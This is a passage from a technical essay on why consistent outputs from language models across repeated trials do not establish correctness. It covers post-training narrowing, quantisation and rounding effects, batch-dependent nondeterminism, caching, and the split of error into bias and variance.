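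Testers can't always see a provider's cache. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which measures how often judge models change their verdicts on the same material, treats its rates as lower bounds because occasional hidden cache hits could only reduce them. Any change between runs rules out a cache that answers every repeat. Adding a meaningless random string to each prompt would also rule out a cache that answers only some repeats, though it makes the inputs slightly different. Response time is another clue. Drammeh's chained trials averaged about 40 seconds each, far too long for stored answers.

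### Narrow distributions that come from training

Training determines the gaps between the scores and can make them so wide that trials agree even at temperature 1. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and produce answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the narrowing with a "branching factor", the effective number of choices the model has for the next token. It is

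B = e^H, where H is the average of −Σ p_i ln p_i over the tokens of an output.

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. B is 1 when one token has all the probability and 4 when four tokens are equally likely. In the three-score example, B is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 1.04 at temperature 0.2. Yang and colleagues found that post-training typically divides B by two to five, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. Post-training can therefore narrow the spread of outputs much as a low temperature does.

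This also shows up in repeated trials. In the MMLU-Redux results, the base version of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B was consistent on 11% of the questions at temperature 1, and the instruction-tuned version on 44%. Grover's two instruction-tuned models kept almost the same accuracy from greedy decoding to temperature 1, while the base model's fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. That comparison had no dense base model, so it can't fully separate the effect of training from that of architecture. The protection from post-training is weaker in small models. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and removed the truncation, the post-trained Llama-3-70B's accuracy on science questions dropped only from 78.5% to 75.9%, while the post-trained 8B model's dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%.

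Some of the narrowing is an improvement, because outputs vary less when wrong answers disappear. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages, with 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The average distance in meaning between outputs to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two post-trained versions. On school mathematics problems, accuracy per attempt rose from 56% in the base model to 93% in one of those versions. But when the researchers compared only correct outputs, 83% of the fall in diversity remained on an instruction-following test, and 38% remained on a set of small programming tasks.

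Post-training can increase variation in wording while reducing variation in meaning. When Olmo 3 wrote stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A tester who compared only the wording would have missed that fall.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards for its outputs, seems to contribute to the narrowing. According to *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the entropy of the first token falls steadily during this training and ends up lower after training on high-reward examples than on low-reward ones.

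Models' tendency to repeat themselves across samples is easiest to see in open-ended requests, which have no right answer to converge on. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 25 models 50 times on each of 100 such requests, at temperature 1.0 with a top-p of 0.9. For 79% of the model-request combinations, the average embedding similarity among the responses was above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this threshold is too low, because between 20% and 32% of pairs that answer the same request with different ideas also exceed it. Their objection weakens the finding but does not overturn it, because pairs in the original study exceed the threshold two to three times as often.

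Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models each write 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Only 2.9% compared it to a glacier, which is no less correct. If a developer ran ten fresh trials at temperature 1 and got a river every time, the stability would be a property of the system, so the second premise would hold. But the result would still show only which answer training had made likely, and training can also make a wrong answer likely.

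### When the product runs at the same temperature

If a model is tested at temperature 0.2 and the product will also run at 0.2, a developer can reasonably say that its behaviour at 1.0 doesn't matter, because the settings are part of the system. Likewise, if a company ships a model with greedy decoding, greedy trials are the right ones to run. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because they make refusals more stable. Stability seen in trials carries over to the product, but only for the same settings and input.

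The seed matters as well as the temperature, because a test on one fixed seed gives little information about a product that uses a fresh seed for each request. Even when the test and the product use the same settings, less likely outputs still occur. In the three-score example at 0.2, an output departs from the most likely path in 6.5% of requests. Ten trials would all follow that path about half the time, but a product with 10,000 such requests a day would produce about 650 outputs that depart from it. If each output had 100 such choices instead of ten, only about half of outputs would stay on the most likely path.

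Output stability can vary more between inputs than between settings. Larsen sorted the harmful requests by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. Testing only the self-harm requests would have made the model's refusals look very stable.

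Unfamiliar text in the input also widens the distribution. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of a post-trained Llama model's next-token predictions. The median corresponded to 1.02 effective choices on the model's own chat replies and 5.7 on ordinary web text. Models were also less certain when they continued a reply that another model had started. Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a partial plan and one message from the environment. The branching factor was higher when the message disrupted the plan than when it reported expected progress, although the effect was smaller in heavily post-trained models. An agent that gives identical outputs while its tools work normally may therefore vary more after an unexpected error, even if the temperature stays the same.

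Greedy decoding outputs the same token whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.51. Some software returns each token's probability along with the text, so a developer can find tokens that were only slightly more likely than an alternative without running more trials.

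## How quantisation and rounding change outputs

Variance across trials also depends on rounding, because a computer stores a model's numbers with limited precision and rounds the result of almost every calculation. If a rounding error is the same in every run, it can change the answer without adding variance, so repeated trials can't reveal it. Errors that vary with conditions such as the server's workload add variance even with greedy decoding, but trials reveal them only if those conditions change during the test.

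### Rounding weights to 4 bits

Developers usually release a model with 16-bit weights. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, which saves memory and often time. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so a typical 4-bit method splits the weights into groups of 64 or 128 and gives each group its own scale. It divides each weight by its group's scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. When the model runs, the software multiplies the stored number by the scale to get an approximate weight.

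Suppose a model computes each token's score as a weighted sum of three inputs, 1, 2 and 1, and the six weights below are quantised as one group. The largest weight is 0.70, so quantising to whole numbers from −7 to 7 gives a scale of 0.70/7 = 0.1.

| Token | Original weights | Score | Stored numbers | Restored weights | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.34, −0.26 | 1.12 | 7, 3, −3 | 0.7, 0.3, −0.3 | 1.00 |
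| B | 0.26, 0.31, 0.22 | 1.10 | 3, 3, 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.10 |

If token A's logit is 0.02 higher than token B's, and rounding the weights to 4 bits lowers A's logit by 0.12 without changing B's, then B's logit becomes 0.10 higher than A's. With greedy decoding, the original model outputs A in every trial and the 4-bit model outputs B in every trial, so both have zero output variance. The effect is much smaller at temperature 1, where A's probability falls from 50.5% to 47.5% if these are the only two tokens.

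Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the general condition for such a change. If y_1 is the score of the top token, y_j the score of a rival, and d_1 and d_j the changes in those scores, the top token loses its place exactly when some rival satisfies

d_j − d_1 > y_1 − y_j.

In the example, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.02.

Errors far smaller than those from 4-bit rounding can meet this condition. Du and colleagues compared two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, which keep 7 and 10 binary digits respectively after the leading 1. They ran TinyLlama, the model in Drammeh's study, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. Repeated runs within each format matched bit for bit, but the text differed between formats on 59% to 70% of prompts, depending on the benchmark. Near-ties are common enough to explain this, as the top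 two scores were within 0.001 of each other in 0.7% to 1.4% of steps. If 1% of steps were near-ties and steps were independent, about 63% of 100-token outputs would contain at least one near-tie.

Outputs with different text often give the same result. On a programming benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in BF16 and FP16 for only 26% of problems, but the two programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 98%. Results changed more often on school mathematics. Of 100 problems, the model solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16. Its accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, so a comparison of averages would have missed nearly all of the change.

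### Answers that flip while accuracy stays level

Quantising a model can change many of its answers while barely changing its accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models quantised under six schemes with their 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. One 8-bit scheme caused almost no flips.

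Gains from wrong answers becoming right nearly cancel losses from right answers becoming wrong, even though a four-option question has three wrong options, because rounding changes wrong answers more often. Dutta and colleagues found that models usually assign less probability to their answers when they are wrong, so the top two options are closer together and rounding is more likely to swap them. For Llama-2-70B with one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong answers changed. If such a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, rounding changes 3 right answers and about 5 wrong ones. If a third of those 5 become right, accuracy falls by only about one point, although about 8 answers have changed. In practice more than a third become right, so the fall is even smaller.

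*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports the same cancellation in current "decision models", which choose one option from a fixed list. Over 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model got a net six fewer right than the 16-bit original, because 436 answers changed from right to wrong and about 430 changed from wrong to right. If a company uses these answers to route customers, each change sends a customer to a different place.

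*The Vulnerability Window* offers a simple formula for which answers flip. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) covers reward models, which score answers so that developers can pick the better of two. It treats the quantisation error in the difference between two scores as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the full-precision model prefers one answer by a margin m, the probability of a flip is

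Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 50% for a tie, 16% for a margin of σ and 2.3% for a margin of 2σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below 2σ.

The error in this formula varies randomly from one comparison to the next, but for a given pair of answers and a given quantised model it is fixed, so a rerun under the same conditions repeats it. Ten matching trials of a 4-bit model are therefore no evidence that it agrees with the 16-bit model whose benchmark scores appear in the release notes. To check this, a developer has to run both models on the same inputs and compare them answer by answer.

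Sampling can make the effect of quantisation harder to detect. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tested small chat models on 562 prompts, with a judge that labelled each reply. With greedy decoding, rerunning the same weights changed nothing, while switching to an 8-bit version changed the text of most replies and 3% to 10% of the labels. With sampling, a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run of Llama-3.2-3B disagreed on 19.4% of labels, only slightly more than the 18.9% between two runs of the same 16-bit model.

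Quantisation can also widen the spread of sampled outputs, because it changes the gaps between token scores. In the same study, the average variance of a prompt's label rose clearly for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.075 to 0.103. The rise for Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.091 to 0.101, could be due to chance.

### How much accuracy quantisation costs

Many recent measurements show little loss of accuracy from quantisation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares 8-bit versions with the 16-bit originals. On seven benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.6% at 8 bits and 89.5% at 16, and the 375-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.7 points of the original on every benchmark. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, lost 1.2 points. According to the report, these benchmarks use short inputs and don't establish accuracy on the longest ones. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*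 (2025) found no loss for reasoning models with 8-bit weights and activations (the intermediate numbers that a model computes), or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. *NariQ* (2026) set the precision of each part of Qwen3.8-27B using text the model had written in agent sessions. At an average of 2.5 or 3 bits per weight, the model matched the 16-bit original on long agent tasks.

Losses grow quickly below some number of bits, and they appear first on long, hard problems. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives these accuracies for one reasoning model, using a common quantisation method called GPTQ:

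| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 93.2% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 50.0% | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7% | 38.4% | 27.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 45.6% | 45.6% | 30.0% |

Testing the 3-bit version only on GSM8K would show a one-point drop and miss the 15.6-point drop on AIME. (The 8-point gain on GPQA at 4 bits is probably mostly chance, which suggests how noisy such scores are.) The contrast is starker at 2 bits. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B lost 2.5 points on GSM8K but fell from 93% to 65% on a set of harder problems. NariQ's model also got worse at 2 bits, losing 11.7 points on AIME.

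*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for 3-bit and 4-bit models and suggests that small errors compound over many reasoning steps. Findings differ on whether quantised models also produce longer outputs. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found no increase in length, but in the table, the 3-bit model's outputs were on average 22% longer than the original's, and the 4-bit model's were 7% longer.

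How much quality a model loses to quantisation depends on the method as well as the number of bits. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that converting the models' weights directly to NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia chips, noticeably reduced quality, while the final quantised versions lost very little. It recommends varied benchmarks because agentic coding needs strict formatting. *Mix-Quant* (2026) found that using NVFP4 throughout could substantially harm performance on agent tasks with long inputs. Using it only while the model reads its input, and higher precision while it writes, recovered much of the loss.

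None of these accuracy losses has to show up as variance between trials.

### Sums that depend on their order

Rounding adds variance when the order of the calculations changes. In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but the two can differ when each step is rounded. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again. The more precise 32-bit format, FP32, gives about 1.0043 in both orders.

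A language model adds up long lists of such numbers for every token. A typical graphics processor (GPU) program for multiplying matrices adds in a fixed order, and repeating the same multiplication a thousand times gives the same bits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that many people were therefore mostly wrong to assume that outputs vary because a GPU runs thousands of operations at once and some finish earlier than others.

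According to He, the order of addition changes because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums alone. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. Splitting a sum changes the order in which its numbers are added, so the rounding error differs.

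The server is still deterministic in one sense, because the same requests in the same batches give the same outputs. But a user sees only their own request and can't control how many other people are using the server, so their outputs can vary even with the temperature set to zero.

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two outputs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 outputs began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are right, and scores based only on whether an output contains "New York" would have zero variance. With a limit of 100 tokens, the texts themselves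 would also have been identical.

The remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs, while the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved version took 42.

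Batch size may not be the main cause everywhere. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) tested a model that computed probabilities for existing texts. It found that 99.3% of the token probabilities agreed whether the model processed 8 or 256 texts at a time, as long as the software used the same kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU). Switching kernels changed the results much more. The two findings may be compatible, because reading eight whole texts already keeps a GPU busy, whereas a model generating text adds only one token per request at each step, so small batches are more likely to require splitting the work.

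### Hosted models and different hardware

Before He's explanation, Atil and colleagues had measured how much the outputs of hosted models vary. They ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Individual answers varied more. On college mathematics, Mixtral-8x7B answered 75% of the questions correctly in at least one of ten runs, but only 3% correctly in all ten. Longer outputs tended to be less stable.

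The hosted version of Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all ten runs for 22% of the college mathematics questions, but its full text was never identical across all ten. When the researchers ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were deterministic, so the model itself is unlikely to have caused the variation. They suspected batching and similar optimisations, but could only guess because they couldn't inspect the hosted systems.

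Users of commercial services often have little control over any of this. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study on removing patients' details from medical notes, used Claude models through Amazon's Bedrock service. Results still varied across five trials at temperature zero, and the interface had no setting for a seed. The researchers attribute the variation to rounding and to Amazon's routing of requests across different hardware, although they couldn't observe either directly.

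Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these set-ups for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, and for a model that doesn't write long reasoning.

| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
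| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.04 points | 1.12 points | 0.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 |

On AIME 2024, 9.15 points is a little under three of the 30 questions, which is enough to reverse many published comparisons between models. Twelve teams, each using a different one of these set-ups with a fixed workload, could all find perfect agreement between runs and still report different accuracies for the same model. Each team's rounding error would be constant, and would appear as variance only if someone moved the model to another machine.

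In one example, two set-ups produced the same text up to a certain point. In the first, the most likely next token was "know" at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In the second, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token in each set-up, and the outputs diverged. Averaging many sampled runs reduces such differences between set-ups. At a temperature of 0.7, with 64 runs averaged on AIME, the standard deviation across set-ups was below 0.9 points for every model and format.

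Running everything in FP32 nearly removes the differences, but it needs about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32. On one mathematics test, fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged between set-ups, compared with over 90% for BF16.

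Du and colleagues tried a less computationally demanding way to reduce differences between formats. Their software recalculates the final scores in FP32 only when the top two are nearly tied. This raised the share of identical TinyLlama outputs on school mathematics from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. But the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more requests, which a busy server would use.

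### Restarts and caches

Even an unchanged machine can start rounding differently after a restart. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the effects of this and several other causes of changed answers on the same 2,400 questions. They used two decision models and three engines (programs that run a model), including vLLM and llama.cpp, which is popular for running quantised models on personal computers. The table shows how many answers changed.

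| What changed | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| One type of kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 139 | 84 to 136 |

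On these questions, quantisation to 4 bits changed far more answers than any varying condition did. The largest rounding error was therefore constant across trials, so repeating them can't detect it. The smallest 8-bit effects were about as large as the effect of restarting a 4-bit server. A developer who compares a 16-bit model on one engine with an 8-bit model on another would have trouble telling whether quantisation or the engine caused a difference.

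Restarting a server can change outputs because some software times several kernels at startup and keeps the fastest, and a small difference in timing may change which one it picks. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a vLLM bug report in which this changed greedy outputs between fresh starts. Ten trials on one running server would all use the same kernels, so they couldn't show these differences.

Prompt caching can have a similar effect. In theory, reusing stored results for the beginning of a prompt gives the same numbers as recalculating them, but the additions may happen in a different order. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 tool-using tasks of about ten requests each, at temperature zero, with a fixed seed and one request at a time. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten combinations of model, engine and number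 format.

Outputs generated with reuse often differed from the recalculated ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, at least one token differed in 37% of tasks with 16-bit weights, 60% with 8-bit weights and 83% with 4-bit weights. Repeated runs could also differ, because an additional cache in llama.cpp, on by default, kept material from earlier requests. Two runs disagreed on 31 of 80 tasks with that cache and on 1 of 80 without it. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, the outputs matched exactly.

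The study also explains why 4-bit models diverged more often. The researchers expanded the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. Divergence fell from 82% to 33% of tasks, about the same as for the original model, so the extra divergence came mainly from how llama.cpp calculates with quantised weights. Quantisation can therefore shift the answer by a constant amount and, in some software, also make the output more sensitive to changes in conditions.

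Most of these differences did not affect correctness. On 500 school mathematics problems with 4-bit weights, reuse changed the text of 45% of the answers, but only 12 answers switched between right and wrong. The model solved 453 problems with recalculation and 459 with reuse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Deterministic serving in late 2026

By late 2026, several engines could keep outputs identical under any load, but usually only if the operator switched on a special mode. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the available engines in October in *Flide*. SGLang's mode slowed one model by 34%, and vLLM's couldn't run the Gated DeltaNet layers that replace part of the usual attention mechanism in models such as Qwen3.5. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* reports that, with 32 simultaneous requests, vLLM in this mode handled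 only 55% of its normal traffic. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that SGLang's mode supports prompt caching with two of its three attention programs, and that the tested version of llama.cpp had no such mode.

Operators might leave determinism off because it lowers throughput. A company that needs 100 GPUs for its traffic would need about 180 if each one handled 55% as much. The effect this would remove is fairly small, at least for short answers. When Li and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous clients from 1 to 64, up to 3.2% of answers changed in vLLM and up to 1.7% in SGLang. For the largest Qwen3.5 model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, no more than 0.5% changed in either engine. But these answers were single-token choices from a list, and a long text has many more chances to diverge.

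Li and colleagues promise identical bits from the deterministic mode of their engine, Flide, only if the hardware and software stay the same. An upgrade can therefore change many outputs at once, even if repeated trials agree with each other both before and after it.

### One request at a time

A developer who tests a model on one local machine, one request at a time, removes most causes of varying rounding error, because the batch size and hardware stay the same and no other user fills the cache. Under these conditions, Du and colleagues' outputs matched exactly, as did those in *Same Request, Different Answer* without prompt caching. If Drammeh's 4-bit TinyLlama ran alone on one computer, rounding would probably not have changed its output for a repeated seed either.

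Stable output in a local test carries over if the product will also run alone on the same kind of machine, but it may not carry over to a shared server. The model generated 80 versions of Feynman's biography at temperature zero, and a local test with one request at a time would most likely have found only one. More local trials wouldn't help, because they would all run under the same conditions. To see the variation, the developer has to send the test request while the server is handling other traffic, and repeat this after restarts and with the cache in different states.

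Deterministic serving would make the shared server as repeatable as the local machine, but the repeated output could still be wrong. If the one remaining version of the biography gave a wrong date, all 1,000 readers would get it. TinyLlama repeated its outputs bit for bit in Du and colleagues' tests, but it solved only 2.3% of 300 school mathematics problems.

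## Consistent answers and correct answers

The third premise of the inference is that the repeated output is right. This depends on how far the outputs are from the right answer, not on how far they are from one another. For numerical outputs, a standard result in statistics separates these two distances exactly.

### Squared error as bias plus variance

Let s be the output of a trial and y the right answer. The expected squared error over many trials is

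E[(s − y)²] = (E[s] − y)² + E[(s − E[s])²].

The term (E[s] − y)² is the squared bias, the squared distance between the average output and the right answer. The other term is the variance. The equation follows from writing s − y as (s − E[s]) + (E[s] − y), squaring the sum, and averaging over outputs. The product of the two brackets averages to zero because E[s] − y is constant and s − E[s] is zero on average.

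Suppose two systems estimate how long a delivery will take, and the delivery takes 100 minutes.

| System | Outputs in four trials | Mean | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 96, 100, 104, 108 | 102 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

System A has zero variance but about four times the error of system B. A developer needs only the outputs to calculate variance, but also needs the correct answer to calculate bias. With repeated outputs and no reference answer, the developer can therefore see that A is more stable, but not that it is off by 10 minutes every time.

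Averaging n independent outputs divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged. If B's four outputs are equally likely, the average of four trials has an expected squared error of 4 + 20/4 = 9. For A, the average of any number of trials still has an error of 100.

Expected squared error also splits into squared bias and variance for pass-or-fail scores. If the target is 1 and a trial succeeds with probability q, the expected squared error is 1 − q, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − q)², and the variance, q(1 − q). An agent that always fails has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0. A better agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so variance makes up 90% of its expected squared error.

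### How much of a model's error is variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied such a split to the errors of language models. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving unpredictably, which would appear as variance. In textbooks, the average usually runs over several trained copies of a model. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and took at least 30 samples per question, which is much closer to repeated trials. (On multiple-choice tests they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so that part of their variance comes from the input.)

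Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 20/24, or 83%, for system B and 0 for system A, so a high share doesn't mean a system is bad. For coding tasks, they turned each attempt into a list with a 1 for each unit test it passed and a 0 for each it failed, then measured the list's squared distance from a list of all 1s. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a related formula for probabilities, and squared error gave similar results.

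Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in all the models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The pattern also appeared within single questions, so it isn't only a result of harder questions needing longer reasoning. When the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

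On long tasks, most of the error is variance, so disagreement between trials should expose many of the failures. On short, easy questions, more of the remaining error is bias, which repeated trials can't expose. Measuring bias also requires an agreed answer to compare the responses with. The open-ended safety questions had none, so Hägele and colleagues could report only how much the responses varied.

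They also confirmed the effect of averaging. With o4-mini on graduate science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent often can't average its attempts, because it may be impossible to undo an action in the real world and try again.

### Wrong answers that recur in every sample

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats with the same meaning in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such errors on two sets of short factual questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the greedy answer to each question and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. A separate program compared the answers' meanings by checking whether they implied one another. When the greedy answer was wrong, the error was classed as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same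 meaning and inconsistent otherwise.

Sixteen matching answers don't prove that the model would never answer differently. A model that gives one wrong answer with 95% probability has about a 46% chance of repeating it in all 15 samples. At a higher temperature, the model would probably also vary its answers in some of the cases where it had repeated an error.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 60 and 50. Self-consistent errors would rise from 14% of the total to 45%, so disagreement between trials would reveal a smaller share of the large model's errors. Hägele and colleagues also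 found that errors on easy questions became more consistent as model size increased. None of the nine models is current, and newer ones may behave differently.

Several methods for detecting errors depend on disagreement. Semantic entropy, one of the best known, samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, H is 1.03. If all ten have the same meaning, H is 0. The detector treats a high H as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

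Tan and colleagues tested this and other detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
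|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy falls to about chance because a self-consistent error puts every sample in one group, which gives an H of 0, the lowest possible value. A right answer also has an H of 0 if the model always gives it, and a higher H if the model sometimes gives a different answer. The error can therefore look as suspicious as a right answer or less so, but never more. If 73% of right answers were unanimous, the AUROC would be half of that, about 0.36, which matches the lowest value in the test. The few values slightly above 0.5 probably come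 from grouping mistakes or from drawing new samples.

Using a different model might fix this, but running more trials of the same model wouldn't. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The method in the last row of the table uses this difference. It runs the answer through a second model, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples uses that model's activations to predict whether the answer is wrong. This requires access to the activations, which commercial services rarely offer. A developer without that access could still send the question to a second model and compare the answers.

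### Agents that act consistently are more often right

Agreement between runs can still be a sign of correctness. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found a clear link between consistency and correctness in 8,000 runs. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at temperature 0.7. The questions require combining facts from several passages, and the agent could search for a title, retrieve a text or give its final answer. Mehta called a task consistent if the ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more.

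The last three columns give the percentage-point difference in correctness between consistent and inconsistent tasks after Mehta sorted the questions by difficulty.

| Model | Consistent tasks correct | Inconsistent tasks correct | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | +16.5 | +34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | +6.8 | +15.0 | +8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | −0.5 | +6.4 | −5.8 |
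| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | +11.2 | +6.7 | −5.6 |

The overall gaps are large, between 18 and 45 points, but question difficulty explains much of them. On an easy question, the obvious first search finds the right passage, so the agent takes the same path each time and answers correctly. On a hard question, it tries different paths and often fails. Consistency and correctness would then go together even if neither affected the other.

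To control for difficulty, Mehta grouped the questions by the average score of all four models. Within the groups, most gaps in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent answers shrank. Claude's almost disappeared on easy questions, where it was right more than 90% of the time whether or not it was consistent. When Mehta treated difficulty as a continuous variable, the correlation between consistency and accuracy remained significant for Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama but not for Claude. This control may be slightly too strict, because the difficulty measure includes each model's own score, which absorbs some of the effect.

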